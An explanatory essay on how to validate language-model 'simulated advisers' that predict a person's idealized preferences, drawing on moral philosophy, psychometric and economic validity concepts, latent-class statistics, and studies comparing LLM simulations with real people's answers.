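# Validating predictions of a person's idealized preferences without ground truth

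## What an idealized preference is and why nobody can observe one

An idealized preference is what a person would want after some stated improvement, such as learning every relevant fact, removing contradictions among their wishes, or reflecting for far longer than anyone has time to. The improvement is the idealization procedure. Several theories in moral philosophy hold that what is good for someone depends on preferences of this kind, not on what the person wants today. Until recently, the only way to consult an idealized person was to imagine them. Now large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can process a great deal of material about someone and predict what that person's idealized self would advise. An AI system in this role is a simulated adviser. Because the idealized person does not exist, there is nobody to ask whether the prediction was right.

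Suppose Ana, a 71-year-old widow with two grown children, plans to leave her whole estate to her family. She gives a simulated adviser her letters, some old diaries and the transcript of a long interview, and asks what she would want if she were fully informed and had reflected on the decision. The adviser predicts with 70% confidence that she would leave a third of the estate to charity. If it had forecast rain with 70% confidence, Ana could wait a day and see, and over a hundred such forecasts she could count whether it rained about seventy times. She can't check the prediction about her will this way because she can't observe her idealized preference.

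### Ideal adviser theories

Hume and Adam Smith both held versions of the idea that the reactions of a suitably placed spectator are the standard for moral judgments. Roderick Firth gave it a modern form in 1952. According to a summary from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, his ideal observer knows every nonmoral fact, can perceive or picture everything, has no personal stake, feels no distorting passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The observer's knowledge is limited to nonmoral facts because it would be circular to define moral facts by the reactions of someone who already knew them.

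Firth's observer is not any particular person. Later theories of what is good for an individual replace the observer with an improved version of that individual, and Rosati (1995) points out that they kept much of the older structure.

Richard Brandt's 1979 version comes closest to a procedure a person could carry out. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, vividly and at the right moment, and the rational desires are those that survive. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. Murphy (1999) also notes that Brandt requires only established facts, whereas Peter Railton and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick require full or perfect information.

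Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, presents an account he first published in 1986. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination and faultless means-end reasoning. The question for A+ is what he would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's actual position, rather than what he wants for himself. In Railton's example, Lonnie is a traveler who feels wretched abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids, but he would still want Lonnie to drink them. On this view, a person's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing."

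Michael Smith describes this difference using two models. On the example model, a person should do what their idealized self would do in ideal conditions. On the advice model, they should do what their idealized self would want them to do in their actual conditions. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, argues that only the advice model is plausible, and Ana's case shows why. An idealized Ana has no reason to hire a lawyer because she knows all of inheritance law, but the actual Ana should hire one.

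Smith also holds that idealized desires can justify an action only if everyone's would turn out the same, since otherwise they would be too arbitrary to justify anything. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he concedes that his argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994) for expecting such agreement fails. Two excellent philosophers could each reason their way to a coherent set of desires, one utilitarian and one not, and he had no way to say which of them had started from credible premises without assuming where ideal reasoners end up. He now hopes to derive shared moral requirements from the nature of agency. If idealized people all converged, the simulated adviser could learn about Ana's circumstances from her diaries, but not about her idealized values, because those would be the same as everyone else's. Giving a model personal material to learn about her idealized values makes sense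 only if people can still differ after idealization.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines idealizing subjectivism broadly, as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain evaluative attitudes toward it after some idealization procedure. Evaluative attitudes include desires, judgments, commitments and plans. He motivates the view with eight cases in which someone's present attitude seems mistaken, and three of them show how broad the term "idealization" has to be.

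In the case of factual mistake, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no experiences. Somebody could tell him this, and that one fact would be enough to make him stop caring about its happiness.

Francene prefers a vacation in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays to trade tickets around the circle. Carlsmith stipulates that on reflection she would rank New York first, then San Francisco, then Los Angeles. But consistency alone doesn't determine that order, because she could drop any one of her three preferences and be left with a consistent ranking, each with a different city on top. Which ranking is hers depends on a further fact about how she would resolve the conflict.

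Ernesto's problem is weakness of will. A boulder has trapped him, and he will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He knows all the relevant facts but cannot bring himself to want to do it. If he could step back and think calmly, he would want himself to do it, so the procedure in his case has to change his state of mind rather than his information.

The word "because" in Carlsmith's definition separates his version from Railton's. For the idealizing subjectivist, the idealized attitude makes the thing valuable. For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear liquids good for him, and those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. Railton can therefore point to something observable. He describes a second traveler, Tad, who is in the same state, wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Over years of travel, Lonnie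 might come to want the right drinks by trial and error. But observers see only Tad's recovery, which is a sign of what Lonnie-Plus would advise only if Lonnie-Plus cares about recovering. Ana gets no such feedback, because her will takes effect when she is dead.

Rosati remarks that not everything a fully informed person would want herself to want belongs to her own good, so theories that base well-being on idealized desires need to restrict which of those desires count. An idealized Ana might want the third to go to charity purely for the sake of strangers. The adviser's prediction would then be correct about her idealized preference, but the bequest might or might not be good for Ana. Evidence that the prediction is correct therefore doesn't by itself support any theory of well-being.

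### How a language model becomes a simulated adviser

A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it already has. If that text describes a person and ends with a question to them, the model will tend to produce an answer that fits the description. Researchers already use this to let models stand in for people. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reports experiments in which a model asked people about their preferences. To find out whether they could automate the evaluation, the researchers also had models answer in place of people, each using a short generated persona that described a hypothetical person's preferences in the relevant domain.

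Turning a persona into a simulated adviser takes two changes. The material must describe a real individual, as Ana's letters, diaries and interview do (how closely such simulations match the real person's answers is a separate question). The prompt must also tell the language model to idealize that person. For example, it might ask the language model to suppose that Ana knew all the facts relevant to her will, had vividly imagined the consequences, had removed any inconsistency in her views and had reflected for as long as she liked, and then to state what this Ana would want the actual Ana to do. The last clause makes the request follow the advice model. Without it, the language model might describe what the idealized Ana would do with her own money.

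The output is a predicted attitude, which consists of a recommendation, usually with reasons, and a degree of confidence if prompted for one. The 70% might be a number the model wrote when prompted for it or the share of repeated runs that ended in a bequest to charity, and these two quantities can differ.

Nobody carries out the idealization procedure in this process. Ana does not learn or reflect; the model generates text that fits a description of someone who has done both. The prediction can still be correct, just as a forecaster can predict a storm without producing one. But the instruction "on full information" does not give the model any new information. If the model is wrong about what charities achieve, its idealized Ana will be wrong in the same way.

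It is also unclear how much of an idealized preference exists before the person reflects. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses conversations with a language model to help people work out how they want an AI agent to behave. It builds on behavioral research according to which people seldom have ready-made preferences about unfamiliar situations and instead form them as they reflect. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), however, people who had talked to the model did not have noticeably different preferences from people who had not. The two findings probably do not conflict, because one of the tasks in the 2023 experiments concerned email addresses, which few people need to reflect on deeply. A will is closer to the kind of decision on which reflection could create a new preference. If so, the adviser has to predict the result of Ana's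 reflection and cannot find it in her diaries.

### The target

V\*(p, I) is the attitude that person p would have after idealization procedure I. As in Railton and Smith, this attitude is about what the actual p should do in p's actual circumstances. In Ana's case, p is Ana as she is this year, I is full information and long reflection, and V\*(Ana, I) could be the share of her estate that she would then want to go to charity. The adviser estimates that share at one third.

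"What Ana would really want" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the idealization procedure, I, and Firth's procedure may well give a different answer from Railton's. Firth's observer is disinterested and dispassionate, which would remove Ana's special attachment to her own children. Railton's A+ gains knowledge and reasoning ability but isn't required to lose any attachments. Firth's procedure could easily produce a large gift to charity and Railton's none.

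V\*(p, I) is a counterfactual because it concerns what would happen under conditions that do not hold. Many counterfactuals can be tested. In a drug trial, researchers never see the same patient both with and without the drug, but they can estimate its average effect because some patients do take it. They can't do this for full idealization because the treated group is empty. Nobody has ever had full information about anything as complicated as their own life, so there are no fully idealized people whose average answer could stand in for Ana's.

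No amount of money could make Ana fully informed, because a human brain could not hold everything relevant to where her money might go and what it would do there. Carlsmith suggests picturing the fully informed self as a being with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose values the original person might find incomprehensible. Ana can partially idealize her preferences by, for example, reading about charities for a month or talking the will over with her children. But a month of reading would only show what she wants after a month of reading, which is V\* for a much weaker procedure. These steps also change her. Once she has talked to her children, she cannot find out what the reading would have done on its own, and by the time she has finished, her health, savings and family may have changed too.

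To keep his test close to what could happen, Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the information "would actually diminish it." *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* replies that the word "would" keeps the test counterfactual, whatever adverb he adds. The reply is correct about the general definition, but Brandt's version still has an advantage over one that requires omniscience, because a person can at least begin cognitive psychotherapy.

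### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose that the adviser's answer for Ana is off. The fault could lie in any of three places.

The adviser may have a wrong picture of the person now. Ana's letters could describe her volunteer work at length but never mention that she once promised her son the house. People's own statements are also unreliable. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, some participants described preferences that differed from the ones they showed when they looked at actual email addresses, and people deceive themselves more about a will than about an email address.

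Or the adviser may know Ana as well as her sister does and still misjudge how information and reflection would change her. It might predict that facts about cheap, life-saving medicine would move her, when facts about what her daughter's care will cost in twenty years would actually move her.

The last possibility is that the adviser predicts V\*(Ana, I) perfectly, but I is the wrong procedure, so its result should carry no authority for Ana. The procedure might require a detachment that she would reject as a distortion of who she is. Philosophers disagree about whether any procedure is the right one, and Carlsmith argues that attempts to single one out tend to be circular.

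A little notation shows how the three combine. Let s be the truth about Ana now and ŝ the adviser's picture of her. Let F(s, I) be the share that she would really choose after procedure I, which is V\*(Ana, I), and let G(ŝ, I) be the share that the adviser predicts. Let J be the right procedure, if there is one. Then the total error is

G(ŝ, I) − F(s, J) = [G(ŝ, I) − G(s, I)] + [G(s, I) − F(s, I)] + [F(s, I) − F(s, J)]

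The brackets hold, in order, the error about Ana now, the error about how she would change, and the error in the choice of procedure. These errors can cancel. Suppose the adviser predicts 33%, but would have predicted 20% with a correct picture of Ana. Suppose also that she would choose 25% after procedure I and 33% after procedure J. The three errors are then +13, −5 and −8 percentage points, which add up to zero. The adviser is right about Ana by luck and could be badly wrong about her neighbor.

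The notation also clarifies what the 70% covers. An adviser that follows its instruction takes I as given, so its confidence can reflect doubts about who Ana is and how she would change, but not about whether I was the right procedure to ask about. Ana could therefore trust the adviser's number completely and still reasonably put less than 70% on the claim that she ought to change her will.

There is no ground truth, or independent record of the correct answer, to score the prediction against, so anyone checking the adviser has to use proxies, which are observable stand-ins for the idealized preference. The candidates are the simulation's accuracy on people's actual answers, agreement between repeated runs, experiments that give information to randomly chosen people, comparisons with better-informed people, and people's corrections of their own inconsistent choices. The other candidates are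 the conclusions people reach after organized deliberation, simulations of such deliberation, the person's later endorsement of the prediction, and attitude changes already recorded in long-running surveys.

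## How to judge a measurement that has no true value to compare with

Psychologists measure anxiety and intelligence, and economists measure what a cleaner river is worth to the people who live near it, without a true value to check their results against. Both fields have had to work out what counts as evidence that such a measurement is valid, and most of the proxies for Ana's idealized preference are versions of their methods.

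A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it captures what the researcher wants to measure. The environmental economists Bishop and Boyle (2018) compare the researcher to an archer in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*. The archer is reliable if the arrows land close together and valid if they land around the bull's-eye. When the true value is unobservable, the researcher can see the arrows but not the target. If Ana's adviser recommended giving a third to charity on every run, its recommendations would be reliable, but the right answer could still be to give nothing.

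### Construct validity

Testers usually validate a test by comparing its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of what they care about. For example, an employer can give applicants a test with wooden blocks and later check whether the high scorers do better work.

For many psychological attributes, no criterion is good enough to validate a test against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. The rating is no more authoritative than the test, so agreement between them shows only that both reflect some common factor.

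Cronbach and Meehl call an attribute of this kind a construct, meaning one that psychologists postulate people have and expect to be reflected in their test scores. To validate a test of a construct, researchers need a theory that connects the construct to things they can observe, and they check the theory's predictions. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that makes up the theory a nomological network, and they insist that at least some of those laws involve observables.

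Their main example is a test, X, that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. But X might instead measure academic ambition, which would also make failure upsetting. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety fits this pattern. Varied predictions are stronger evidence than similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit all of them.

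An idealized preference is a stranger construct than anxiety, because Ana has some level of anxiety now but will never be in the condition that V\*(Ana, I) concerns. A theory could still connect it to observables. One such theory is that accurate facts about charities usually move people toward what they would want with full information. If so, giving people like Ana such facts should shift their preferences in the direction the adviser predicted.

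If they shift the other way, the adviser may be wrong, the experiment may have been a poor one, or the theory may be false, since a single fact can lead someone away from where all the facts together would take her. The researchers cannot tell which from the result alone. A successful prediction isn't proof either. Cronbach and Meehl write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" The success will also persuade only people who accept the theory behind the prediction.

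A measure can nevertheless become more trustworthy than the standard that first supported it. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. They then found that thermometers gave different observers the same answer and made other regularities more precise, such as that samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading. Eventually physicists also had a theory of why mercury expands. Today we trust a thermometer even when the room feels warmer than the reading. A simulated adviser might similarly start by matching people's own careful judgments and end up correcting them. To justify overruling Ana, though, it would need some equivalent of the melting points, and it is hard to say what that would be.

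Even psychologists use the term "construct validity" more often than they do this kind of validation. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### The economists' version

Stated-preference economists use surveys to find out what people would pay for things that no market sells, such as cleaner water. The true value they are after is a person's maximum willingness to pay. Bishop and Boyle define it by the equation

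v(P, Q₀, y) = v(P, Q₁, y − WTP)

Here v is the level of well-being the person can reach, P is prices, Q₀ and Q₁ are environmental quality before and after the improvement, and y is income. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the payment that would leave the person exactly as well off with the improvement as without it, and so indifferent between the two. Nobody can observe this payment because indifference is a state of mind.

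Economists therefore ask several narrower questions about a survey, and each has a counterpart for Ana's adviser.

*Content validity* depends on whether the question used in the procedure is the right one and is clearly worded. The prompt "What would Ana really want?" would fail because it doesn't specify how to idealize her preferences.

*Construct validity* has two parts. The theoretical part is whether answers change as theory predicts. For instance, fewer people should agree to pay as the price goes up. In Ana's case, if her daughter no longer needed expensive care and everything else stayed the same, the adviser's predicted gift to charity should not shrink. Changing only the color of Ana's house should not affect the prediction at all. We can run these tests without knowing the true answer, as long as we have a view of what should and should not matter to her.

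The convergent part is to check whether different methods of measuring the same thing agree. Bishop and Boyle cite a review by Richard Carson and colleagues, which found that survey values were on average 0.89 times as large as values inferred from behavior, such as how far people travel to a lake. Bishop and Boyle find this encouraging for such different methods, but warn that two methods can agree because both are biased in the same direction. Ana could compare a prediction from her letters with one from her interview, or compare the result of asking for a percentage with the result of asking a series of yes-or-no questions about particular bequests.

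A test of *criterion validity* compares the method with a measure that people already trust more. Economists have compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. J. J. Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis of 28 studies found that the stated value was on average 2.6 times the real one, although the median ratio was only 1.35. Bishop and Boyle think the gap may be exaggerated, because researchers in many of these experiments stressed to participants that nothing depended on their answers. They still regard criterion tests as the strongest kind of evidence, but caution that a good overall match can hide errors that cancel out.

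A criterion test depends on the presumption that the criterion is better than the measure being tested. Without that presumption, Bishop and Boyle point out, it is only a convergent test. Suppose Ana reads about charities for a month and then disagrees with the adviser. Her new view counts as a criterion only if there is reason to think it is closer to V\*(Ana, I) than the adviser's prediction is. Otherwise, two fallible measures disagree and nobody knows which one to correct.

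Researchers usually check *reliability* by running the same survey twice, but the thing being measured can change in between. When people in Spain were surveyed about an oil spill, they put a higher value on its effects in 2006 than in 2009, and the researchers attributed the drop to the recession. If Ana's adviser gave a different answer next year, after her health changed, the new answer might be right for her new situation. Repeated runs on the same day avoid this problem, though they raise others.

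### Six models and a water-quality survey

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026), released in October, applied this framework to language models. It used a survey that Christian Vossler and colleagues had given to households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Respondents voted on policies that would improve water quality, measured from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded), in return for an annual household tax for five years.

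Alexander and Kling told each model that it was advising a four-person household with a stated income. They chose this role because an adviser makes a mistake if it recommends paying less for one policy than for another that delivers strictly less, whereas a survey respondent might answer that way because of ordinary cognitive limits.

The nine scenarios combined three improvements with three regions. The first improvement raised every area by one level, the second brought every area up to at least Level 3, and the third brought every area up to at least Level 2. The region was the household's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or the full study region, which contained the home and was about 25 times larger. Each scenario had ten possible taxes, from $20 to $3,000 a year, and three household incomes ($35,000, $75,000 and $200,000). Six models voted on every combination ten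 times, producing 16,200 votes, all but two of which were readable.

The most basic test was whether yes votes became rarer as the tax rose. At an income of $75,000, two models failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 runs across both watersheds, even at a tax of $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax for the distant watershed, but voted yes almost regardless of the tax for the household's own watershed. For the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the share of yes votes fell steadily, to 0% and 8% respectively at the highest tax.

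The scope tests checked whether a model put a higher value on getting more. Bringing every area up to Level 2 achieves everything that bringing it up to Level 3 does, so it should be worth at least as much. The only violation came from Haiku and was small enough to be noise. The distant watershed should be worth less than the household's own, and the models valued it at less in all 33 comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score. The full region contains the household's watershed, so it should be worth at least as much, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued it at less in five of eight scored comparisons. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison.

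The income test was easier. Willingness to pay should rise with income, and it never fell in 69 comparisons. But many of the values at the highest income were above $3,000, so the survey could not measure them.

Sonnet 5 and Terra therefore passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score, but their dollar values were much higher than people's. Alexander and Kling estimated each value by fitting a curve to the votes and finding the tax at which yes and no were equally likely. At an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human means from the original survey, and Terra's about six times. For a one-level improvement in the local watershed, the human mean was $316 a year, while the estimates were $1,155 for Sonnet 5 and $1,623 for Terra. The models' values also rose much faster with income than people's usually do.

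The human means are not ground truth either, because people's answers to such surveys are uncertain and a good adviser might see benefits that they overlook. But Sonnet 5 and Terra also differ from each other by hundreds of dollars on the same policy for the same household. If there is one right amount for that household, at least one of them is wrong, and the theoretical tests did not detect this.

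The models' answers were also inconsistent when the form of the question changed. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked the four older models to name the highest tax the household should accept. Haiku's median answers ran from $575 to $1,650, although it voted yes to $3,000 every time at a lower income. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

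Alexander and Kling conclude that passing the tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. A model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. An adviser could likewise apply the same formula to every widow in Ana's position, such as a tenth of whatever the children don't need, and respond sensibly to every change in the case without learning anything about Ana.

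The failures are more informative, but they also need some caution. The prompt always listed No before Yes, and Alexander and Kling have not yet swapped the order, so a bias toward one option could explain Haiku's flat curve. The study also covers only one survey and one kind of good. Alexander and Kling did not test whether a model's answers change when the wording invites agreement, which is a worry for Ana if her prompt shows that she hopes to hear that family comes first.

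### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

If two methods agree often enough, we can conclude that both are usually right, provided one strong assumption holds. Statisticians have made this inference precise.

Suppose two advisers each answer a yes-or-no question about a large number of people: would this person, once idealized, leave anything to charity? They give the same answer in 82% of cases. Assume that both are right equally often, with probability a, and that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one adviser on some person doesn't make a mistake by the other any more or less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

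a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82

The solution is a = 0.9, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. We seem to have found that each adviser is 90% accurate without knowing a single correct answer.

If the advisers instead tend to make the same mistakes, they could both be right in 41% of cases and both wrong in another 41%. They would still agree 82% of the time, but each would be right only half the time, which is no better than a coin flip.

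| | Both right | Both wrong | Only one right | Agreement | Accuracy of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81% | 1% | 18% | 82% | 90% |
| Shared errors | 41% | 41% | 18% | 82% | 50% |

The agreement rate limits the advisers' possible accuracy only in the 18% of cases where they disagree. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of those. We can't tell from the data how often they are both right in the other 82%, because shared errors also count as agreement. Their accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

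Independence doesn't remove every ambiguity. The equation has another solution, a = 0.1, in which both advisers are usually wrong. If their accuracy can differ, one could be perfect and the other right 82% of the time.

A third adviser can make it possible to work out the advisers' accuracies when they are unequal. In the simplest case, an adviser's accuracy a is the same whether the right answer is yes or no, and c = 2a − 1 measures how far it is above chance. If errors are independent, the rate A at which two advisers agree satisfies 2A − 1 = c₁c₂. Three advisers give three such products, which are enough to find all three values of c, up to a common change of sign. If the first two agree 82% of the time and each agrees with the third 74% of the time, the products are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. The accuracies are then 90%, 90% and 80%, provided the advisers do better than chance.

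*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) develops a general method of this type for errors in patients' records. According to *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), one of its examples involved five anesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method starts with a guess at each patient's true state, such as the majority opinion. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each rater errs, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this latent-class analysis because the true state, or class, is hidden.

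Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without knowing who has the disease, if researchers apply both tests in two populations where the disease is not equally common. The six unknowns are each test's false-positive and false-negative rates and the share of people with the disease in each population. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, and since their shares add up to one, each population provides three independent numbers. The two populations therefore provide six equations for the six unknowns, as long as each test has the same error rates in both populations and its errors are independent of the other test's.

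Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of true cases. These estimates could be checked because another team had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them. So the method can work, at least for missed cases, but there is no equivalent of a bacterial culture to confirm Ana's idealized preferences.

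Hui and Walter say independence is reasonable when two tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) warn in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the assumption fails when tests rely on the same biological principle. Two simulated advisers given the same letters have much the same problem. If the letters never mention that Ana promised her son the house, both advisers will miss the promise, and they will agree. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes about how reflection changes people, and repeated runs of one model have even more in common.

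It can be hard to tell from the data whether raters have made the same mistakes. Walter and Irwig analyzed chest X-ray readings by three radiologists, who had independently examined films of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that one reader missed 36% of true cases, while the other two missed 24% and 25%. But Walter and Irwig note that the results would also fit if the two apparently better readers had made the same mistakes. With three raters, fitting the model uses all the information in the data, leaving none to test whether the raters' errors are independent. With four or more, researchers can detect some kinds of shared error, but not a mistake that every rater makes on the same cases, because the answers look the same as they would if everyone were right.

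Errors shared by only some of the raters can do more than inflate everyone's score. They can make the worse raters look better than the good ones. Suppose two similar advisers are each right 60% of the time and agree with each other in 96% of cases. Each person also has a relative, like Ana's sister, who has never seen the letters. The relatives are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the advisers', so they agree with each adviser in 56% of cases. With those three agreement rates, the formula above gives an accuracy of 98% for the advisers and 56% for the relatives. A researcher who trusted these estimates would keep the advisers and discard the more accurate relatives. Torrance (1994), in a master's thesis at McMaster University, found the same pattern in medical tests, with the method underestimating the error rates of raters whose mistakes go together and overestimating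 those of the independent ones.

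## How well simulated people match the answers real people give

The easiest way to check Ana's adviser is to leave out the idealization. If the procedure I changes nothing, V\*(Ana, I) is what she wants today, which she can report herself. Researchers can hold back some of her survey answers, have a language model answer those questions as Ana, and count how often its answers match hers. This test can reveal errors in the model's picture of Ana today, but not errors in its predictions of how information and reflection would change her.

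Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, tested this on 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and asked it to answer as that person. They excluded the questions they were testing from the survey material and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

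The participants repeated their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so Park and colleagues did not expect a simulation to reach 100%. They divided its accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalized accuracy = (share of the person's answers that the simulation matches) ÷ (share that the person repeats two weeks later)

The interview simulations scored 85% in the 2024 version of the paper and 83% in a revision, calculated from a raw accuracy of 65.7%. Both versions used GPT-4o. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives raw accuracies. The last column below shows them divided by 79.5%.

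| Material given to the model | Normalized accuracy, GPT-4o | Raw accuracy, Claude Opus 5.5 | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 83% | 69.4% | 87% |
| Survey answers | 82% | 69.3% | 87% |
| Both | 86% | 72.8% | 92% |
| Demographics only | 74% | 60.4% | 76% |
| None: the most common answer to each question | – | 59.3% | 75% |

The last row scores 75% without a language model or any knowledge of the individual. A better measure is how much of the gap between that row's 59.3% accuracy and people's own 79.5% each simulation closes. Demographics close about 5% of the gap, the interview half, and the interview and survey together two-thirds. The length of the interview matters less than one might expect, since removing a random 80% of the transcript only lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%.

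Dividing raw accuracy by consistency also means that the same score can reflect different raw accuracies. If people repeat their answers 95% of the time, a simulation needs a raw accuracy of 85.5% to score 90%. If they repeat their answers to yes-or-no questions only 60% of the time, 54% is enough, and flipping a coin would score 83%.

Normalized accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose Ana is torn about leaving anything to charity and has a 70% chance of saying yes on any given day. Two independent answers from her match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A simulation that always says yes matches her 70% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.70/0.58, or 121%. It correctly identifies which way she leans, which is useful, but this doesn't amount to a better understanding of Ana than she has herself. High scores are therefore easiest to get on questions where people are undecided, which are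 also the questions where Ana is most likely to want an adviser.

### Telling one person from another

A simulation can score well on average while giving nearly everyone the same answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in digital twins, which are language models given data about a real person, in this case the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation.

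Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the human's, so a 6 against a 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. They also calculated, for each question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans'. This correlation, which can be high only if the twins' answers vary from person to person as the humans' do, averaged 0.20.

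Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out what such twins were missing. They used an earlier dataset from the same pool of participants, who had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. This let them split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view on that question + noise

A person's general tendency, such as giving higher numbers than other people on every question, accounted for 6.4% of the variation around the average answers. Stable views on particular questions accounted for 54.8%, and noise for the remaining 38.8%. The twins recovered about a tenth of the variation in those stable views, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. The twins still reached 89.0% of people's retest accuracy, but predicting the average answer for everybody reached 92.6%.

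The twins were using some personal information. They explained only 4.4% of individual variation in Peng and colleagues' studies, but this fell to almost zero when Ahn and colleagues swapped predictions between participants. In the earlier dataset, the twins recovered about a quarter of people's particular views on ten policy questions, but less than 1% on 29 others. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted personality scores from each person's writing. Models often achieved low average error by staying close to typical scores, and only a few combinations of model and trait clearly did better.

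Park and colleagues' current results are more encouraging. Their simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. But in the interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Ana's letters may contain much less about how she would divide her estate.

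The games are a harder test. One of them, the dictator game, is closer to writing a will, because a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. Across the five games, no simulation based on a description of the person predicted choices better than using the sample average for everyone, and adding interviews and surveys did not help. The simulations also chose the highest-paying option more often than people did.

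A test against actual answers counts every difference between the model's answer and the person's as an error. But an adviser that is supposed to idealize Ana should sometimes differ from her, because she has made mistakes that she would correct on reflection. If researchers scored it on what Ana says today, it could improve its score by repeating those mistakes. They therefore have to ask the model to imitate her when they test it and to idealize her when they want advice, and success at imitating her may not carry over to idealizing her.

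### Choosing between lives

Preferences about whole lives are closer to the subject of theories of well-being than answers to most survey questions are. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans and GPT-5.4 which of two lives, described in short stories, they would prefer for themselves. It used 28 stories that covered work, family, friendships and death, and randomly varied details such as income and age at death.

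Two people who saw the same pair made the same choice 61% of the time. With no information about a given person, GPT-5.4 agreed with them about 66% of the time, or 68% if it reasoned before choosing. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time. Dividing the model's agreement by 74% gives a normalized accuracy of around 90% for a simulation that isn't tailored to any individual.

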